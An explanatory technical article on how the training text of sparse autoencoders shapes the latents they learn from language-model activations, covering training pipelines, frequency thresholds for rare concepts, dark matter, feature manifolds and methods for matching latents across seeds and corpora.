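# How the training text of a sparse autoencoder shapes the features it learns

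## How a sparse autoencoder is trained on a language model's text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal computations of a language model. The language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few pieces from a set of thousands or millions. Many of the pieces match things a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another that responds to neuroscience. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their behaviour. Researchers use it partly in the hope of catching deception or other faults that do not show in a model's outputs.

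An SAE trains only on the activations a language model produces as it processes a particular body of text, so the features it learns depend on the text as well as the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the coverage of the training text as a separate bottleneck from the design of the SAE.

### Activations and superposition

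Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers that update one vector per token. That running vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token, and each layer then adds to it twice. The attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP step (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network applied at each position separately) transforms what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified:

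h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Below, "activation" means the vector at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a residual-stream activation has 4,096 numbers.

A single number in a model's activation vector rarely means anything by itself. The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model has many more of these directions than dimensions, and the directions overlap slightly.

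For example, two dimensions can represent three properties if each property is assigned an arrow of length 1 and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. If only the first property is present, the activation lies along the first arrow. Its dot product is 1 with that arrow and −0.5 with the other two, so a unit that sets negative values to zero identifies the right property. When two properties are present at once, each scores only 0.5, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel out. This kind of packing works as long as few properties occur together, which is why sparsity matters.

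Both hypotheses remain unproven. Barez and colleagues point to representations that no single direction captures, and to work showing that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when the model has enough neurons to give each concept its own. They regard linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of non-negative strengths, most of them zero. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

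f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a function that enforces sparsity. If x has n numbers, f has M, with M much larger than n. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent writes. The columns together form the dictionary. All four quantities start from random or fixed values, and training adjusts them to lower a loss:

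loss = average over the training activations of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f) )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S on using many latents, weighted by λ. The average runs over the activations from the training corpus, so a different corpus gives a different average to minimise.

Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative strengths to zero and uses the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm) as the penalty.
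- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, k per token on average, so that some tokens get more latents than others.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets strengths below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

Training could lower the L1 penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. This would leave the reconstruction unchanged and switch off no latents. Many recipes prevent this by holding each column at length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes another fix, which multiplies each strength by the length of its column before adding up the penalty.

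The training text also influences when a latent counts as active, as well as the direction it writes. A JumpReLU SAE learns its thresholds during training on the corpus. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) give the finished SAE one global threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches.

### Latents and features

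The literature often uses "feature" for two things. Templeton and colleagues use it for the units of their SAE. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, call those units latents and keep "feature" for the properties that the language model is supposed to represent. The second usage is better here because the effects of training text show up where the latents and the properties differ. A model can represent a property for which the SAE has no latent. An SAE can also have latents that match no property. In the largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had 34 million latents, about 65% were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens.

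A low loss does not show that an SAE's latents match the model's features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could assign one to every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, without learning any useful structure. High scores on some common interpretability measures are also weak evidence of a match. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite comparisons in which SAEs trained on language models with randomised weights earned interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models.

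### One article's way through the pipeline

Suppose a 3,000-token web article about repairing mechanical watches ends up in the training data of an SAE for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

The first step is to choose a training corpus. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the Pile, an English collection of academic papers, books, code, web pages and Wikipedia, as the standard choice, and lists Gemma Scope among the projects that used it. The claim about Gemma Scope appears to be wrong, since Lieberum and colleagues report training it on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. Bussmann and colleagues used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Researchers tend to train on broad text, but they don't all use the same corpus.

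It is easy to confuse this corpus with the data that the language model itself learned from. The Qwen3 models from Alibaba show the difference, because at least three groups have trained SAEs on them with different text:

| SAEs for Qwen3 models | Text run through the model |
|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | Qwen's own in-house pretraining data |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) | FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages |
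| *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) | A sample of the pretraining corpus of SmolLM2, an unrelated model |

The language model's weights stay frozen throughout, so the watch article only supplies the activations that Llama already computes for such text. An SAE whose corpus has no text about watches is never trained on those activations, whatever Llama has learned about watches.

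The trainer then formats the text. Our article goes in as plain text, but a conversation would normally carry special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. For conversations, the trainer also decides who writes the replies. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took user prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma models generate the answers to train SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3. They started with SAEs already trained on pretraining-style text and continued training them on the chats.

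The pipeline then cuts the text into context windows. Bussmann and colleagues used windows of 128 tokens, which would split the article into 24 pieces, the last one short and perhaps padded. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens, and O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used 1,024 in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. The model has no access to text outside the window, so it processes a sentence at the start of a window without the paragraphs that came before it. Window length therefore changes the activations even when the words stay the same.

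The frozen model then runs on each piece, and the pipeline records the activations at the chosen layer. These may come from the residual stream or from the output of an attention or MLP step, a choice that concerns the model more than the text. At 16-bit precision, the activations for the article take up about 23 MiB. Larger datasets need much more storage. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB to store 8 billion activations, at higher precision, for a single site in Gemma 2 9B.

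The activations at some token positions are then discarded, so the SAE is not trained to reconstruct them. Gemma Scope leaves out padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope filters out activations with extremely large norms, many of which belong to the first token of a sequence.

The surviving activations are shuffled in a buffer so that those from neighbouring words do not reach the autoencoder together. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues shuffle activations in buckets of about a million. They suspect that a more thorough shuffle would help little, though they did not test this. O'Neill and colleagues hold some 30,000 windows in memory and refill the buffer when it is half empty. Lieberum and colleagues also rescale all activations by one fixed number, so that the same λ has roughly the same effect in each layer.

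An SAE can train on the same stored set of activations several times. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how this repetition affects reconstruction. They fixed the total number of training examples at 128 million for an SAE with about 16,000 latents. With one million distinct web-text activations, each replayed 128 times, the SAE reproduced 58% of the variation in held-out activations. With 128 million distinct activations it reproduced 64%, but 8 million were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best result. These are single runs without error bars, and the measure is an average over all tokens. Replay can improve the fit to what the stored set contains, as Koriagin and colleagues note, but it cannot supply a feature that the set lacks.

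Finally, the SAE trains on one batch at a time, commonly 2,048 or 4,096 activations, computing the loss and adjusting its weights slightly after each. If our article sits in a shuffled bucket of a million activations, a batch of 4,096 contains about 12 of its tokens on average. Each counts as much in the loss as any other token, and a latent for watch escapements would help reconstruct perhaps one of them. This is the main reason rare concepts are hard for an SAE to learn. Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, or roughly 244,000 batches of 4,096. The Gemma Scope SAEs were each trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens.

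### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. If four tokens activate 20, 35, 50 and 15 latents, L0 is 30. A lower L0 means sparser activations. For the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, L0 was below 300, out of as many as 34 million latents.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

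where the variances are summed over all dimensions. Take activations with just one number each, with values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens. Their variance is 5. If the SAE returns 3, 4, 6 and 7, the errors are −1, 0, 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.5, and explained variance is 1 − 0.5/5, or 90%. Some papers give the remainder instead, as the fraction of variance unexplained.

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations. It is based on cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. Suppose cross-entropy is 2.0 with the real activations, 12.0 when zeros replace them, and 2.5 with the reconstructions. Zeros add 10 to the error and the reconstructions add only 0.5, so loss recovered is 95%.

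That figure can make an SAE look better than it is, because the baseline puts zeros into the residual stream, which damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to report the increase in cross-entropy directly.

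The three measures pull against each other. Anthropic published results for SAEs on the residual stream of a small four-layer model, where raising λ bought sparsity at the expense of accuracy:

| λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

Comparing explained variance between two SAEs therefore means little unless their L0 is close.

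A reconstruction score means little without knowing the text it was measured on. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs of the same size and sparsity on the same layer of Llama-3.1 8B, using a different kind of text for each, and tested each on held-out text of the same kind. Explained variance was about 68% for web pages, 67% for mathematical text and 72% for Python code. Lieberum and colleagues likewise tested mostly on text from the distribution they had trained on. *SAEBench* (2025), a public benchmark, computes its core scores on 128-token stretches of OpenWebText regardless of what text the SAE was trained on. It masks the start, end and padding tokens because some SAEs were never trained on them.

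## Why rare concepts get no latent

The training loss averages over tokens, so a latent for a rare concept barely lowers it. Because an SAE has a limited number of latents, they tend to go to concepts that lower the loss more.

### What a latent saves

Take an SAE with an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length 1. Suppose that a feature, whenever it is present, adds a vector of length a to the activation, in a direction that no existing latent helps to rebuild. Without a latent for the feature, the reconstruction misses the whole vector, and the squared error is a². A latent of strength f in the right direction cuts the error to (a − f)² but adds λf in penalty:

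loss with the latent = (a − f)² + λf

This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. Subtracting that from a² gives the saving:

saving per appearance = a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)²

If λ is 2 and a is 5, the latent's best strength is 4. This lowers the loss by 16, from 25 to 9 (1 of error and 8 of penalty). A latent for a feature with a strength of λ/2 or less doesn't lower the loss, however common the feature is.

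For a feature that appears on a fraction p of all tokens, the average saving is:

saving per token = p(a − λ/2)²

An SAE with M latents reaches its lowest loss by giving them to the M features with the largest savings. A strong feature can make up for being rare, but only to a point. With λ at 2, a feature a thousand times rarer than our example would need a strength of about 127 instead of 5 to save as much. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reach the same ordering from a model in which all features are equally strong. In their model, the latents go to the most frequent features, and each extra latent goes to the next most frequent.

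The same language model can yield different dictionaries from different text because the training corpus sets p, while the model largely sets a.

### Where the simple account fails

The derivation assumes that every feature is a single direction at right angles to all the others, that each feature has constant strength, that each latent represents one feature, and that training finds the best allocation. Constant strength is the least important of these assumptions. If strength varies, the result changes little, because the saving is then the average of the formula over the appearances where a exceeds λ/2.

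Features in superposition overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this overlap can make features vanish from the latents even when every feature has its own latent. One example represents three features as arrows 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier illustration of superposition. When all three are present, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their latents come out at 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the features are lost. The paper's analysis guarantees full recovery only when features are so sparse that two almost never occur at once.

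Other latents may also combine to reconstruct much of a rare concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York state would together pick out. A dedicated latent could then reduce only the remaining error. If existing latents reconstruct all but 1 unit of a vector of length 5, and λ is 2, adding a dedicated latent to them does not lower the loss. A concept may therefore still be present in the reconstruction even though the dictionary has no single latent for it.

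When concepts appear together in the corpus, an SAE can merge them into one latent even if the model represents them separately. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare this to a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and could use one word for the pair. If two features always appear together in the training text, no SAE can separate them from that text alone.

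Peng and colleagues also prove a weaker version of the frequency rule that requires neither orthogonal features nor an L1 penalty. It applies to dictionaries that allow a fixed number of active latents per input, provided that no two features always occur together and that small groups of directions remain distinguishable. A near-optimal dictionary with m latents then recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features less common than the m-th. If the feature ranked i has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of m. This guarantee is loose, since their simulated dictionaries recovered far more features.

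### Boroughs, elements and the threshold for a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found that their SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Each search used a prompt that named the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. This method would have missed a suitable latent that ranked sixth, so the true share of concepts with a latent may be somewhat higher. But closing the gap with the model's knowledge would take many such misses.

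They then compared how often a concept appears with whether it has a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single word expresses clearly, and counted how often each word appeared in text resembling the SAE's training data. The count is crude, since the count for "lead" the metal also includes "lead" the verb. Even so, nearly all the elements that appeared often in the text had a latent, and the rare ones did not.

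The pattern was regular enough to give a rule of thumb. In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents (those that are not dead). Applying the rule to each SAE gives these approximate thresholds:

| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Alive latents | Even chance of a latent at about |
|---|---|---|---|
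| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 appearance per 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 per 12 million |

The largest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower, because so many of its latents died. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided. They speculate that the rule reflects Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a population has a frequency proportional to 1/n.

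By the same rule, an SAE needs around a billion alive latents to learn a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. It may also need more training text. If a concept must appear some fixed number of times for the SAE to learn it, the number of tokens needed rises in proportion to the number of latents. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would then take more than 80 times as much text.

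This evidence leaves the cause of the missing latents unclear, because the SAEs trained on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's own pretraining data. A concept that was rare in the SAE's training text was therefore also rare in the model's. The missing latents could come from a low p, because the concept seldom appeared in the SAE's training text, or from a low a, because the model had learned only a faint representation of it. Templeton and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each contributes. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes the SAE's training text but keeps the model fixed.

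### What a little domain text does to frequency

Changing the training mixture changes p directly. If a share m of the corpus comes from one domain and the rest from the web, a concept's frequency is:

p = (1 − m) · p_web + m · p_domain

Suppose that watch escapements are mentioned once per 10 million tokens of web text and once per 10,000 tokens of text about watchmaking. A corpus of 400 million web tokens then contains about 40 mentions. Replacing 0.5% of the corpus (2 million tokens) with watchmaking text adds 200 mentions and leaves nearly all of the original 40, for a total of about 240. Escapements become about six times as frequent, while concepts found only in web text become just 0.5% less frequent.

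Under the rule from the Claude SAEs, an SAE needs about 10 million alive latents to have an even chance of learning one for escapements at the original frequency, and about 1.7 million at the new frequency. Those figures aren't reliable for another model or SAE recipe, but their ratio gives a sense of how much a small amount of text might reduce the dictionary size needed.

The gain depends on how concentrated the concept is in the domain. If it is r times as frequent there as on the web, the mixture multiplies its frequency by 1 + m(r − 1), where m is the domain share. Escapements have an r of 1,000. A concept with an r of 10 would gain only 4.5% from the same 2 million tokens. Raising the domain share to 5% would multiply the frequency of escapements by about 51, and training on domain text alone would multiply it by 1,000. A tilted loss leaves the frequencies unchanged but gives extra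 weight to poorly reconstructed tokens, so some appearances of a concept count for more.

A concept's frequency relative to other concepts also matters. The added text makes mainsprings and balance wheels more common along with escapements, so escapements do not overtake them, but all three become more common relative to web concepts. If the number of latents stays fixed, some web concepts near the threshold will lose theirs. A small domain with a few hundred distinctive concepts displaces few web concepts. Oversampling many domains at once displaces more, and oversampling every domain by the same factor leaves relative frequencies unchanged.

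### Dark matter

Counting boroughs works only for concepts someone thinks to look for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) studied the reconstruction error for signs of unlearned features, which requires no list of concepts. They call the part of the activations that an SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter".

Their test measures how well a linear function of the activation can predict the SAE's error, which can help distinguish features the SAE lacks from features whose strength it misjudges. Suppose an activation is (u, v), where each number gives the strength of one feature, and the SAE has a latent only for the first. Its reconstruction is (u, 0) and its error is (0, v), so a fixed matrix that sets the first number to zero and keeps the second turns any activation into its error. But when an SAE misjudges the strength of a feature it has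 learned, the mistake comes from a nonlinear encoder, so a fixed matrix should predict it less well.

Engels and colleagues applied the test to public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 stretches of the Pile, each 1,024 tokens long, and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 of the remaining activations and tested it on another 97,000. The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE.

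A second regression predicted only the squared length of the error and did better, at 70% to 95%. Missing features would explain this as well. If the error is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, each with a typical strength, then the sum of those directions weighted by their typical strengths is a vector whose dot product with the activation approximates the error's squared length.

The effect of width is consistent with this interpretation. At a fixed L0, the linearly predictable part of the error was smaller in wider SAEs, as expected if they had learned some of the missing features. The unpredictable part stayed about constant in the middle layers but fell a little in some others.

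Engels and colleagues also trained one new SAE on the predictable part of the error left by an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and another on the rest of that error. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for two parts that are supposed to differ in kind.

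Missing features cannot explain all of the predictable error. Any dense signal that occupies its own set of directions would also pass the test, but an SAE could not learn it at any width because it has no sparse description. When Engels and colleagues extended their trends to much wider SAEs, some predictable error remained. They also checked the method on artificial activations with known amounts of added noise. The method separated the sources of error well when they built the activations from real SAE latents, but failed when they used random vectors. They did not vary the training corpus, so the test can show that features are missing but not that rarity is the reason.

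### Whether a wider dictionary reaches the rare concepts

A wider SAE needs more compute and may still give a rare concept no latent. Michaud and colleagues describe how the extra latents could go to a common feature that already has several, instead of to the next most frequent feature. This could happen when a concept occupies a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, instead of a single direction. The days of the week, for instance, lie roughly on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with a handful of latents or with dozens, each active on a short arc. In a toy experiment with points on a circle, each additional latent lowered the loss a little, and the gains stopped only after dozens of latents. If the curved feature is common enough, its fiftieth latent may lower the loss more than the first latent for a rare concept would.

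The outcome depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the ith most common feature fall as i^−(1+α), and let the loss on a feature fall as n^−β when it has n latents. The nth latent on a feature then saves an amount proportional to p · n^−(1+β), and the best allocation makes this marginal saving equal across features. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as:

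features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary 100 times wider finds only about 25 times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number found. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was curved, and it found 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on α and β, and nobody knows either value. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly latent frequencies fall off in two Gemma Scope SAEs, with measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. This appears to be a mistake, because by their own definition the slope equals −(1+α), which would make α negative and tiling harmless. They also point out that latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature frequencies. The Claude results don't determine α and β either, because in this model a threshold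 that falls in proportion to the number of alive latents is consistent with both Zipf's law without tiling (α near 0) and heavy tiling with β near 0.

Their own best argument against the bad case is geometric. Real features vary in strength, so the points should fill a band around the circle instead of a thin ring. On artificial shapes with that variation, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Tiling should also leave many decoder directions almost parallel, but they found few such directions in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a near-duplicate, but in the one they examined closely, the duplicates were all dead.

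Later evidence suggests that some tiling happens. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama-3.1 8B. SAEs broke these shapes into pieces, with some latents responding to a narrow range of values and others overlapping redundantly. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture "dilution". It makes curved concepts hard to identify by looking at one latent at a time, but we can't tell from this finding how many rare features lost a latent as a result.

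The most direct test of width gave more encouraging results. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, and more frequent features were more likely to persist. The larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad latents and added a longer tail of specific ones. The frequency account predicts this pattern, and runaway tiling would prevent it. However, even the largest SAEs had far fewer latents than the 100 million in the simulation.

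They also found that recovery of a feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per input as the largest ones, so having too few active latents per input (too low an L0) can look like having too few latents in the dictionary.

None of these experiments includes a list of the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides one by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. The features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, and their frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. The standard test trains an SAE on 200 million samples with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features.

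Each latent was scored as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers, trained on labeled examples of the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974, so the information needed to detect those features was available. The design with the best reconstruction recovered features poorly, which is a reason not to judge coverage by explained variance.

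Lack of examples cannot explain the shortfall, since even the rarest feature appeared about 100,000 times in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of it to the narrow dictionary. When features outnumber latents, an SAE can lower its squared error by mixing several features into one latent, instead of giving each of the most common features its own latent and ignoring the rest. A wider SAE should mix features less, though probably no SAE for a large language model has as many latents as the model has features. The benchmark's rarest feature is also 5,000 times more common than watch escapements were in our original training mixture, so the benchmark tests the middle of the frequency range much better than the rare end.

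## Measuring how a dictionary changes with its corpus

The frequency argument predicts that an SAE trained on watchmaking text will have latents that an SAE trained on web text lacks. To test this, we would train both SAEs and compare their dictionaries, but latents come in no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE doesn't correspond to latent 12 in the other. Even two SAEs trained on the same text differ a lot, because training starts from random values.

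### Matching latents by direction

Most comparisons start from the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, and the best match among 131,000 random directions would reach only about 0.07. Studies usually count a pair as a match at 0.7 or above. That is far above chance, but two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, and about half of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

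The next decision is which pairs to compare. Suppose one dictionary has separate latents for wristwatches and wall clocks, while another has a single latent for clocks and one for chess. The cosines are:

| | Clocks | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Wristwatches | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wall clocks | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Best matching assigns each latent its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. The first dictionary's wristwatches and wall clocks latents both match the second's clocks latent, so 100% of the first dictionary has a match. Starting from the second dictionary, only clocks has a match, so the figure is 50%. One-to-one matching uses each latent once and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. It pairs wristwatches with clocks and wall clocks with chess, for a total of 1.1 against 0.9 for the alternative. Only the first pair counts as a match,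 so the figure is 50% for either dictionary.

Here, one dictionary split a latent that the other kept whole, but best matching hides the split and one-to-one matching makes wall clocks look like a new concept. For SAEs of equal size trained on the same text, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the two methods agreed almost completely on which latents had a match. The choice of method could matter more across corpora, since training on text from one domain can lead an SAE to split that domain's latents.

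Comparing decoder directions also ignores the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore use a stricter definition of a shared latent. They use the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between two autoencoders, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

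Papers also summarise the cosines differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the fraction of latents with a best cosine above 0.7, and the fraction that meet the stricter definition. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the cosines of one-to-one pairs, which avoids a threshold. They reach 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and argue that dictionaries can be much more consistent than earlier work suggested. This average does not determine the fraction of latents that are shared, because every latent could have a match at 0.8, or three quarters could match perfectly while the rest reach only 0.2. Paulo and Belrose saw two clusters of cosines, one high and one low, which is closer to the second case.

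### Matching latents by what activates them

Two latents can write the same direction on different tokens. We can detect this by running both SAEs on the same text and comparing their strengths token by token. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines direction and activation into one error, which measures how badly one latent's contribution to the activations reproduces another's:

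error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths across tokens, and r is the size of the second list relative to the first. The error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a latent that is never active. Suppose two latents have identical directions and are each active on 100 tokens at the same strength, but share only 50 of those tokens. Then c and r are 1, ρ is 0.5, and the error is 1. By this measure, replacing the first latent with the second is no better than removing the first, even though their decoder directions match perfectly.

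Li counts a replacement as good if the error is at most 0.25. If two latents have a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, even when both are active on exactly the same tokens. Many pairs counted as shared would therefore be poor substitutes for each other.

Li experimented on models that process images. For matched latents from SAEs trained with different seeds, Li removed each latent separately from the model's activations and compared the changes in the model's output. The two changes were close for between 12% and 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When Li kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoders among the latents, the changes were not close for any pair. Nobody has shown that the same percentages hold for language models, but the formula applies to any SAE.

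Comparing activations is also limited by the choice of test text. A latent for drug dosages is almost never active on general web pages, so a test on web text gives little evidence about whether the other SAE has an equivalent. Testing on both training corpora helps.

Some studies compare the meanings of latents instead. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), a language model writes a caption for each latent from the tokens that activate it, then judges whether two captions are similar. Captions can reveal a bad match, but two latents can share the caption "medical terms" and still activate on different words.

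### How much changes with the seed alone

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting values differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared about 30%.

Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap between SAEs fell with wider dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training.

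The unshared latents are often easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. If the first SAE had trained on legal text and the second on web text, the citation latent would have looked like an obvious effect of the corpus.

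The least frequently active latents were most often missing from dictionaries trained with other seeds. These include the latents for tail concepts, which the corpus should affect most according to the frequency argument. So we expect the largest corpus effects among the latents that vary most between seeds, where the effects are hardest to distinguish from noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this noise for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 runs had a matching decoder direction at the 0.7 threshold. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, so two runs picked at random should share about 75% of their latents. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller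 model and dictionary and ignored the encoder when matching latents.

The design of the SAE also affects how many latents reappear. At a similar L0, only 0.3% of a ReLU SAE's latents failed to reappear, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the opposite on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where TopK SAEs recovered the true directions better (an average cosine of 0.97 against 0.63). Their TopK SAEs had the correct k and exactly as many latents as there were features, which nobody can arrange for a real model.

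Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents are mostly different descriptions of the same structure. For example, several overlapping features might lie in one plane inside activation space. An SAE trained with one seed might describe that plane with two arrows pointing north and east, while an SAE trained with another seed might describe it with two pointing northeast and northwest.

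Several results support this. The directions of one seed's unstable latents accounted for another seed's unstable latents nearly as well as for that first seed's own. In an artificial dictionary with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane, SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, while the latents for the confined features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The unstable latents also contributed little to reconstruction, and many responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word.

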